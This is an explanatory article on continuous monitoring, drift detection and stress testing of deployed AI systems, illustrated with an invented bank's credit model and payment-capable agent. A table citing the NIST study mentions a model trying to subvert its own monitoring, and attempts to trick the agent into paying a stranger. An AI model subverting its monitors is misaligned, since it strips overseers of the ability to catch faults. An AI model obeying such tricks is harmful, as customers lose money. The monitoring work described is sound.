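# Continuous monitoring and simulation-based stress testing of AI systems: the tools, and what requiring them in a standard would involve

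## What monitoring and stress testing mean for an AI system in use

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring it repeatedly after it goes into use. Stress testing means running it under conditions more adverse than normal and comparing the results with a limit set beforehand. Organisations use the two together to find out whether a system that passed its tests before release still works and would keep working if conditions got worse. Software teams monitored their products in service long before modern AI, but it is not yet settled how much monitoring and stress testing a standard should require of those who supply or run AI systems. A standard is a published technical document of requirements, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

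Monitoring tracks how a system performs with real customers and inputs, so it cannot show how the system would behave in a recession that has not happened. A stress test estimates that behavior by simulating a recession, and its accuracy depends on how well the testers construct that recession. The trade outlet Risk.net reported in *As Covid snaps credit models, lenders turn to stress-testing* that banks' credit models lost predictive power in the unprecedented economic conditions of the coronavirus pandemic, and that lenders turned to scenario analysis, which estimates how specified conditions would affect their loans.

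The examples from here on use an invented bank with two AI systems. The bank built its own credit model, which predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. In normal conditions 4% of the predictions are wrong, and the bank has set a limit of 7%. Its customer-service agent is a language model connected to the bank's software, so it can take actions such as making payments as well as answer questions. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, so a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 affects ten customers a day.

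The bank bought the agent from an outside company, which runs it on its own servers. That company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The bank is both provider and deployer of the credit model.

### Why tests before release are not enough

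Conditions change after a test, as an example from lending shows. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 from the American online lender LendingClub, then ran them on 293,057 of its loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities of default no longer matched the actual outcomes. A bank that checked only the ranking would have missed this and priced loans using inaccurate probabilities. The researchers could not tell from the data what had caused the mismatch. When they planted artificial changes in the data to test their method, it detected only the larger ones, so subtler kinds of drift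 may have been present too.

A model does not become outdated at a fixed time. In the experiments in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025), models predicted 2022 loan defaults markedly worse from 2018 data than from 2019 data, but performance did not fall evenly with each extra year. Retesting only at set intervals would therefore sometimes catch the decline too late.

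Language models add another difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. With settings unchanged, the share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt but only 15.5% on five attempts out of five. For an agent that makes payments, the lower figure matters more because customers cannot choose which run they get.

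The variation persisted at "temperature 0", a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next word and should in theory give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 repeats of one prompt at that setting gave 80 different answers. The main cause was that the number of requests the server was processing at once changed the order in which it added numbers, which changed the rounding. After engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Whoever runs the servers can make this fix, but for the agent that is the provider, not the bank. The fix also doesn't stop answers from varying when customers word the same question differently.

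Laboratory tests also tend to leave out those customers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and a current one might ask better questions, but only a test with real users could establish how much better.

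Providers with large testing programmes have faced the same limits. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the infrastructure behind the company's Claude models. One fault, starting on 5 August, sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests were misrouted. The company's evaluations did not capture the problems users reported, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

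In the spring of 2026, users again noticed a problem that tests had missed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug in its coding product kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. These accounts come from the company itself, but admitting that its tests missed the failures does little to serve its interests. A deployer like the bank could see its agent get worse without having changed anything itself.

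### Benchmarks, audits and incident reports

People in the field use several related terms loosely. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, scored in the same way for every system. Developers mostly run benchmarks before release to compare systems. A benchmark need not include adverse conditions, and a low score does not by itself mean the system has failed. An *audit* is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria at a particular time, often by an outsider. An auditor may use monitoring records as evidence, or check whether the organisation monitors at all.

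*Incident reporting* collects accounts of harm, or of near misses, after somebody has noticed them. It can't measure how often problems occur, because it has no denominator. Forty complaints about the bank's agent show that something is wrong, but it could have gone wrong in forty conversations or in four thousand. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that members of the public report experiences they consider problematic, and that an organisation pool these reports over time to evaluate the system as a whole. This is closer to monitoring, though it still depends on who chooses to report.

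### Logs, traces and labels, and who holds them

Monitoring needs records, such as logs and traces. A *log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. A *trace* is the set of linked log entries showing every step the system took on one task. For the bank's agent, these steps might include the customer's request, the account lookup, the payment instruction and the confirmation. Without the trace, the bank can see that money went to the wrong account but not which step introduced the mistake. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the beginning.

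*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes deciding before release which outcomes a later evaluation will have to measure, and designing the record-keeping around those outcomes.

A log shows what the system did but not whether it was right. To judge an output, the bank needs a *label*, which is the correct answer or real outcome. Labels often arrive late, or never. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) gives a common label for credit models: whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the loan. With monthly instalments, a borrower who never pays reaches that point after about four months, but the bank cannot count a loan as good until the full year is over. If the error rate for loans made in January doubled to 8%, past the limit of 7%, the bank would not have the complete figure until the end of the following January. Applicants whom the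 bank refused never produce a label, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. Most of the agent's conversations have no label either, unless a person or another model reads and judges them.

The evidence is split because whoever runs a piece of software usually holds its logs. The agent's provider has the technical logs of the model and its servers. The bank has the payment records, the complaints and, for the credit model, everything. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same split across the industry. A model's developer does not know how people are using it unless a deployer tracks this and tells the developer, and deployers can see little of what outside suppliers do with their data.

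Sharing the logs is not simple, because they may contain personal data that the holder cannot legally disclose without consent. Privacy promises to business customers may also restrict sharing. Access can be limited even within one company. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy controls restricted its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Developers track drift and stability, while the adopting organisations check the safety of users and clinical workflow. Data that each party keeps to itself also limit this arrangement.

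### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST study AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest survey of the subject among the works discussed here.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 people, who took part through the NIST AI Consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Rao and colleagues elsewhere put total attendance at over 250, though the three figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. This work produced six categories of monitoring, which partly overlap.

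| Category | An example from the study | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Detecting when a model has become stale | The credit model's error rate, against the normal 4% |
| Operational | Speed on given hardware, and down time | Minutes a day in which the agent is unavailable |
| Human factors | How well people and AI perform together over time | Whether customers understand the agent's answers |
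| Security | Whether a model tries to subvert its own monitoring | Attempts to trick the agent into paying a stranger |
| Compliance | Use in line with the model company's usage policies | Whether staff use the agent for purposes its provider forbids |
| Large-scale impacts | Side effects of use, and which of them monitoring misses | Whether refusals of credit pile up in particular districts |

The main finding is that trusted methods and guidelines are lacking. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. The literature contained the same complaints. The gaps differ by category, which matters to anyone drafting a standard. Practitioners mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality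 and what to measure for compliance.

Rao and colleagues also report that monitoring depends heavily on what the system is used for, an obstacle that a standard would not remove. The bank's limit of 7% wrong predictions is meaningful for a credit model, but for an agent that moves money it would permit 7,000 bad conversations a day.

Nobody recorded the study's workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The organisers invited people to the two smaller workshops for their knowledge of the subject. The team did not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it. It seems safe to conclude that practitioners lack agreed methods, but much less safe to say that monitoring works badly wherever people have tried it.

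The meaning of "continuous monitoring" is not settled. Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement after release as monitoring, and say it is "potentially" continuous. Participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the bank, it could reasonably mean checking the agent every few minutes and the credit model once a month, because checking the credit model more often would not make its labels arrive sooner.

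## Detecting changes in inputs and in performance

The bank waits a year for complete labels on its credit model, but it has every applicant's income, debts and requested amount, along with the model's prediction, on the day they apply. Most monitoring of predictive models therefore starts by using inputs and predictions to infer whether the model still works. That inference can be wrong, because inputs can change without hurting the model's performance, and a model can fail while its inputs stay the same.

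### Data drift, concept drift and performance loss

*Data drift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X that a system receives, compared with a reference period. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, written P(Y | X), the probability that Y is the correct answer given the inputs X. *Performance loss* is a fall in the measure the organisation uses to judge the system, such as the share of correct predictions.

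Suppose the bank sorts its approved applicants into three income bands. The bank lends only to people the model expects to repay, so the only model errors it can observe are defaults.

| Income band | Share in the reference year | Share now | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 4% |
| High | 20% | 30% | 1.5% |

In the reference year, the model's error rate is 0.50 × 5% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.20 × 1.5% = 4%. If borrowers then become richer, as in the third column, and people in each band keep defaulting at the same rate, the bank has data drift without concept drift, and the error rate falls to 3.6%. If borrowers instead became poorer, with a 65/25/10% split across the bands, the error rate would rise to 4.4%, even though the relation between income and default had not changed.

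Concept drift can also leave the average unchanged. If the default rate fell to 4.4% in the low band and rose to 5% in the middle one, the overall rate at the original shares would still be 4%, and a bank that tracked only the average would not notice that its middle-income borrowers had become riskier. Performance can also fall without either kind of drift, for example if a software update restored an old version of the model.

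Practitioners report that they cannot tell from a drift alarm alone why the data changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, which requires no action, a competitor's sale, which requires retraining the model, or a fault in the data feed, which requires a repair.

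### Measuring a change in the inputs

Lenders commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI). It divides a variable into bands and compares the share of cases now in each band (a) with the share in the reference period (e):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

A band whose share has not changed contributes zero, and any other band contributes a positive amount. For the bank's income bands, the three terms are:

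- low: (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35 / 0.50) = 0.0535
- middle: (0.35 − 0.30) × ln(0.35 / 0.30) = 0.0077
- high: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.0405

The total is about 0.10, a common warning level. Many teams treat 0.2 or 0.25 as a large shift. These levels are rules of thumb, and the bank would get a warning here even though its error rate had improved to 3.6%.

The index is also unreliable for small samples, because random variation alone makes it positive. With k bands, n new cases and a much larger reference set, the index averages roughly (k − 1)/n when nothing has changed. With ten bands, that average is 0.18 for 50 new cases, well above the warning level, and 0.009 for 1,000.

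The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* needs no bands. It takes the share of cases at or below each value x, in the reference period (F₀) and now (F₁), and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

At the upper edge of the bank's low-income band, the two shares are 50% and 35%, so D is at least 0.15. The test signals a change when D exceeds 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁)/(n₀n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two periods. This limit is for the usual 5% level, at which chance alone would produce an alarm in about one test in twenty. With 1,000 borrowers in each period, the limit is 0.06, and the bank gets an alarm. With 100 in each, it is 0.19, and a gap of 0.15 does not trigger an alarm. With a million in each, it is 0.002, and the test would flag a shift of a fifth of a percentage point, which is too small to matter to a lender.

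Both measures take one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how variables combine. Suppose that high earners used to ask for large loans and low earners for small ones, and that the pattern then reverses. The distribution of incomes and the distribution of loan amounts could both stay exactly as they were. A multivariate distance compares whole records. One of the best known is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which relies on a similarity score k, equal to 1 for two identical records and close to 0 for very different ones:

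MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are reference records, and y and y′ are new ones. If both sets come from the same source, a new record resembles a reference record about as much as it resembles another new one, and the result is close to zero.

An analyst can use a *permutation test* to decide how large a distance must be to count as a change in the inputs. The analyst pools all the records, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups, repeating the split and the calculation perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the analyst concludes that the inputs have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a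 way to turn a distance measure into a test with a known rate of false alarms.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared five detectors on the Adult Income data, about 30,000 records with 14 variables. Three were PSI, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD. The other two were the least-squares density difference, another distance between whole records, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with one batch of records a day, varied the batch size from 50 to 500, and repeated each run five times. In the first set of runs nothing changed, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

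| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and adversarial validation on up to 46%. MMD, at its default settings, detected almost nothing, probably because a change in one variable out of 14 barely affects how similar whole records are.

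Some of these figures look doubtful. According to the text, a stricter threshold to correct for testing many variables reduced false alarms, but the tables give identical counts with and without it. A test at the 5% level should also produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, several times the number in the table. The small differences between the four lower rows therefore prove little. The PSI result is easier to believe because its direction follows from the formula. Fifty records spread over ten bands are too few for the index to be meaningful, so a bank that approves 50 loans a day would do better to compute it once a month.

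### When the inputs stay the same

Suppose a local employer closes and defaults double in every income band, while the applicants look the same as before. The error rate rises from 4% to 8%, past the bank's limit of 7%. Every share in the PSI formula is unchanged, so every logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the index is zero. The other tests would raise alarms no more often than usual. No formula that uses only the inputs could detect this change, because the distribution of the inputs is the same before and after it.

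*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) simulates this on 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 2008 to 2018, with a model trained on the 2008 loans. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of between 3% and 25% of the loans in each later year and left the inputs unchanged. Four monitors, which tracked the inputs, the predicted scores and two measures of the model's confidence, gave exactly the same values as before. This result was guaranteed because none of the monitors uses outcomes, so the exercise is more a check on the software than a discovery.

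The real drift in those loans is more informative, because the PSI for the inputs and the default rate did not always move together. The PSI doubled from 0.51 in 2009 to 1.00 in 2010 while the default rate stayed at 13%. Between 2015 and 2016 the PSI fell slightly, from 1.44 to 1.39, while the default rate rose from 20% to 24%. A default rate is not a model's error rate, and a real lender would not use its 2008 customers as the baseline for ten years. Even so, a risk manager who relied on the PSI would have worried about 2010 rather than 2016, when defaults rose.

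A model's performance can also decline without a clear warning from the input monitors. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation with 22 input variables in which a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors gave a reliable signal. With so many variables to check, scattered alerts appeared by chance even before the change began.

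Some papers do report detecting concept drift without labels. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) presents two such detectors for radio networks. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were 0.88 to 0.94 for locating devices and 0.80 to 1.00 for spotting faulty links, up to 0.24 above the best older detector. However, the drift in these tests came from locations and faults absent from the training data, which also change the inputs. A real downturn may also change a bank's inputs, for instance if loan applicants arrive with more debt, so the bank might get some warning but can't count on it.

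### Estimating performance without labels

A model that gives probabilities also gives an estimate of its own error rate. If the bank's approved applicants have an average predicted default probability of 4%, the bank can expect about 4% of them to default. This estimate assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the loans with a predicted probability of 10% default, and that there is no concept drift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states both assumptions for its own confidence-based method.

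Many models report more confidence than their accuracy justifies, so the first assumption often fails. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposes *average thresholded confidence*, which does not require calibrated probabilities. The analyst finds the confidence level below which the share of labelled reference cases equals the known error rate. For the bank, whose known error rate is 4%, this is the level that 4% of predictions fall below, say 0.88. If 6% of later predictions fall below 0.88, the estimated error rate is 6%. Some predictions below the threshold can be right and some above it wrong. The method assumes that these two groups are equal in number among the new cases, as they were in the reference data.

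The choice of method can greatly affect how accurate the estimates are. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a test on small photographs with artificial shifts, in which estimates from plain average confidence were off by 40 percentage points on average. Estimates from average thresholded confidence were off by 17 points, or by 8.5 with a separate threshold for each class of image. Even an error of 8.5 points would be too large for a bank that needs to tell 4% from 8%, though loan data might be easier than distorted photographs.

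None of these refinements helps when defaults double but the applicants stay the same. The model receives the same applications and returns the same probabilities, so both methods still give 4% when the true figure is 8%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this failure for credit and fraud models. According to the paper, an estimate updated step by step can stay reliable if the change is gradual enough, but not if it is abrupt.

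Another method, *importance weighting*, reuses labelled cases from the reference period and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. The bank would multiply its low-income cases by 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, its middle-income cases by 1.17 and its high-income cases by 1.5. The weighted error rate is 3.6%, which is correct as long as the default rate within each band has not changed.

The data must also still describe the customers accurately. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score after three kinds of change, 30 times each, and compared the estimates with the true score. *Optimal transport*, the other method in the table, assumes that the customers are the same and only their records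 have changed. The numbers are average errors, so lower is better.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault set activity to zero for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gave almost perfect estimates when users had really changed. After the database fault, it did worse than assuming no change, because it treated active users with a false zero as inactive people likely to leave. When both changes occurred together, neither method did better than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline as they occur and reproducing them on labelled data, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments. The bank would therefore need to find out whether its customers or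 its database had changed before trusting any estimate.

### Hypothesis tests for digital health

Dolin and colleagues want to replace existing informal checks, which they describe as manual and sporadic, with formal tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Their paper covers models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores, but not language models.

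They propose comparing a sample of cases from before release with one from after it, in two stages. The first stage looks for a change in the data. A test for data drift needs only the inputs. Their test for concept drift compares inputs and labels together, so it needs labels, and it presupposes that the inputs have not changed. If a test finds a change, the second stage asks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ that the organisation chose beforehand. With M₀ and M₁ for performance before and after release, the two hypotheses are:

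H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  
H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The bank's model was right 96% of the time and the bank tolerates 93%, so its margin is three percentage points. The bank could also test against the 93% floor without comparing to past performance. Another test checks whether errors have moved from one kind of patient to another. At the bank, the same kind of test could pick up the rise in defaults among middle-income borrowers that left the average at 4%.

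The paper argues for a programme and reports no experiment of its own. Its best feature is the margin, which makes an organisation decide in advance how much loss matters. The first stage has no such margin. It tests whether two distributions are exactly equal, and with enough data it nearly always finds a difference. Solozobov mentions a 2022 study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. The order of the stages also creates a risk. If a hospital can't afford labels for the first stage and tests only the inputs, a change in outcomes alone would never trigger the performance test.

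The paper's decision rule "accepts" the null hypothesis (H₀) whenever the evidence against it is too weak. This happens easily with a small sample, so accepting H₀ does not prove that the model is fine. The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, which is doubtful for patients in one epidemic or borrowers in one recession. The stated error rates apply to a single test, so repeating it every week produces more false alarms unless the threshold accounts for the repetition.

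Dolin and colleagues also object to replacing drift tests with a model that keeps learning from new cases. They say such a model needs frequent labels, can adapt to random noise, and makes it hard to establish later which version made a decision.

### Working with few labels

The simplest use of scarce labels is to check a random sample. The closer the observed error rate is to the limit, the larger the sample has to be. If the bank has outcomes for 1,000 loans and 80 defaulted, the observed error rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 10%, so the true rate could still be within the 7% limit. With 3,000 loans and 240 defaults, the lower end of the interval is just above 7%. A bank that made only 1,000 loans a year would need three years of lending to get a sample that large.

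For some systems, an organisation can buy labels, for instance by paying a radiologist to reread a scan, but a lender has to wait for them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested a monitor that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. When labels arrived immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm came several 1.7-day steps late. With the delays typical of mental-health outcomes, which range from months to years, the alarm never came within the simulated period.

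Dolin and colleagues suggest replacing late outcomes with earlier ones that tend to predict them. Hospitals already use readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90 days. The bank could count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments, which would give it some evidence within a few months. The early outcome can stop predicting the later one, for example if a new reminder service prevents early missed payments but not eventual defaults.

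Choosing which cases to label also helps. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a 2021 method by Kossen and colleagues that selects cases according to how much they are expected to contribute to the model's total error. Anyone who does this has to correct for the selection afterwards. If the bank checked doubtful cases five times as often as others, each doubtful case would have to count a fifth as much, or the model would look worse than it is.

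When labels arrive quickly, software can monitor a model's errors directly. Two comparisons from 2026 conflict on how well the standard detectors do this. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranks ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of the data, highest for finding real changes, though it is prone to false alarms. It ranks DDM, which raises an alarm when errors rise well above their earlier level, among the detectors that limit false alarms but respond more slowly. In *What Changed?* (2026), DDM raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. ADWIN, adjusted until it raised none, missed 60% of the changes in one standard artificial dataset. Every detector that the researchers could adjust this way still raised an alarm when only the inputs had shifted. The two papers used different data and settings, and a bank would learn more from testing the detectors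 on its own past loans than from either comparison.

None of this produces labels for people the bank turned down, who never had a loan to repay. Lenders therefore train and monitor their models on previously approved loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) identifies training on these loans as a source of bias. If the bank's model began to refuse many reliable people, the measured error rate might stay at 4% or even fall.

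With *reject inference*, lenders try to fill the gap by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved. The method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a second, simpler model to assign outcomes to some of them, and deliberately adds more defaults than repayments. The guesses are still based on data from people who got loans. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. A bank can find out directly by lending to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If a fifth of them defaulted, 500 such loans would result in 100 defaults, and the results would still take a year to arrive.

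### What teams use, and the tools they use it with

The research gives little evidence of how these methods perform in ordinary use. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 100 academic works and 36 from outside academic publishing, such as company documentation and technical reports. Their search ended in early 2025 and left out language models and papers that only presented a new detection method. Statistical tests and distances between distributions were the most common techniques for finding drift. Nearly half of the works proposed monitoring that needs no labels. Only about 13% involved an evaluation in industry, while 53% relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or similar studies and 24% offered a solution with no real evaluation. Nearly 70% of the works from outside academic publishing reported no limitations.

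The review found Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow most often. Grafana and Prometheus are general software for collecting and displaying measurements, so a team has to supply its own drift calculations. The table compares three specialised tools and one cloud service, Google's Vertex AI. It draws on Naveed and colleagues and on *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024).

| Tool | Inputs needed | What it computes | Blind spots | Maintained in 2026? |
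|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently | Reference and current data; labels for accuracy | Data drift and, with labels, loss of performance | Concept drift with stable inputs, until labels arrive | Unconfirmed, but Singh used it in 2026 |
| NannyML | Labelled reference data; current inputs and predictions | Data drift, and estimated performance without labels | Estimates can fail under concept drift | Unconfirmed |
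| Alibi Detect | Reference and current data | A yes-or-no answer on drift, for one variable or whole records; also outliers and attacks | Whether the drift affects performance | Unconfirmed, but Singh used it in 2026 |
| Vertex AI | Data from a model that runs on Google's cloud | Drift in inputs and predictions, and changes in which inputs drive the predictions | Concept drift that leaves inputs and predictions the same | Unconfirmed |

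Evidently and Alibi Detect still ran in 2026, but this doesn't prove that anyone is fixing their faults, so a bank would want to check any tool's recent release history before relying on it. The 2024 comparison of the three specialised tools is already old for software. It found that Evidently was best at detecting data drift in general and NannyML was best at dating a shift and judging its effect on accuracy, according to *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025).

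*Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* makes the point that tools can disagree even when they offer the same test. NannyML, Evidently and Alibi Detect may all include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but they can differ in how they prepare the data and set the alarm level. Two banks could therefore run a test of the same name on the same loans and get different results.

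## Deciding when a change warrants an alarm

With every monitoring tool, the bank has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is too low, staff investigate problems that do not exist, and if it is too high, the bank keeps lending with a faulty model. A *false alarm* is one that goes off when nothing relevant has changed. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm it causes.

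### Why a one-off test fails when repeated

Suppose the bank runs a drift test on each day's applicants at the usual 5% significance level. Each test then has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if nothing has changed, so the bank can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) from an unchanged system, and the first will probably arrive within two weeks.

Repeatedly testing a growing set of data can also produce too many false alarms. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on experiments comparing two versions of a website, notes that testing until a result looks significant can raise the probability of a false alarm to 100%, given enough data. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a repeated z-test, a standard check for a change in an average, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous use raised them on about 3%.

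The default settings of common software can produce frequent false alarms. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran seven detectors from an open-source library on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change. Four raised a false alarm before the change in over 90% of the streams. The comparison put two of those four at a disadvantage, because they need each prediction marked right or wrong, and Farran's cut-off marked about half of all predictions wrong even before the change.

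The bank could divide the 5% among the year's 365 tests. To raise an alarm, a day's result would then have to lie about 3.6 standard errors from normal instead of 1.6, so moderate changes would take longer to detect. Each test would also use only that day's data.

With any given method, the bank can reduce false alarms only by accepting a longer delay or obtaining more labels. Labels for the agent cost money, and labels for the credit model take time. A better method makes fuller use of each label, so the bank can have fewer false alarms with the same delay and number of labels.

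### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories faced this problem long before AI. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore:

new total = max(0, old total + x − T − K)

For the bank, x is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and T is the normal error rate, 0.04. K is an allowance, usually half the increase the user wants to detect, so it is 0.02 for a rise from 4% to 8%. Each wrong prediction adds 0.94 to the total and each right one subtracts 0.06, but the total never goes below zero.

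At an error rate of 4%, the total falls by 0.02 per case on average, so it stays near zero. At 8%, it rises by 0.02 per case on average, so it takes about 250 cases to reach an alarm level of 5 and about 500 to reach 10. Because the total cannot go below zero, a year of good results does not cancel out the bad ones that follow.

Even with a stable model, the total will eventually reach any alarm level by chance. Users therefore choose the level by its *average run length*, the average number of cases before a false alarm.

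### A test that allows any number of looks

Another kind of test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is still fine.

The bank starts with a score of 1. For each wrong prediction it multiplies the score by 0.08/0.04 = 2, because an error is twice as likely at an error rate of 8% as at 4%. For each right prediction it multiplies by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. The first few cases might go like this:

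| Case | Prediction | Multiply by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.958 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Right | 0.958 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Wrong | 2 | 1.84 |
| 4 | Right | 0.958 | 1.76 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2 | 3.52 |

If the error rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × (0.92/0.96) = 1. The bets are fair, so the score does not grow on average. Statisticians call such a score a *test martingale*. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the idea to the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939.

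*Ville's inequality* states that a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, say 1 in 10, the gambler could stop at $20 and end up with at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the error rate stays at 4% or below and the cases are independent, the bank's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whether it checks the score once a year or after every loan.

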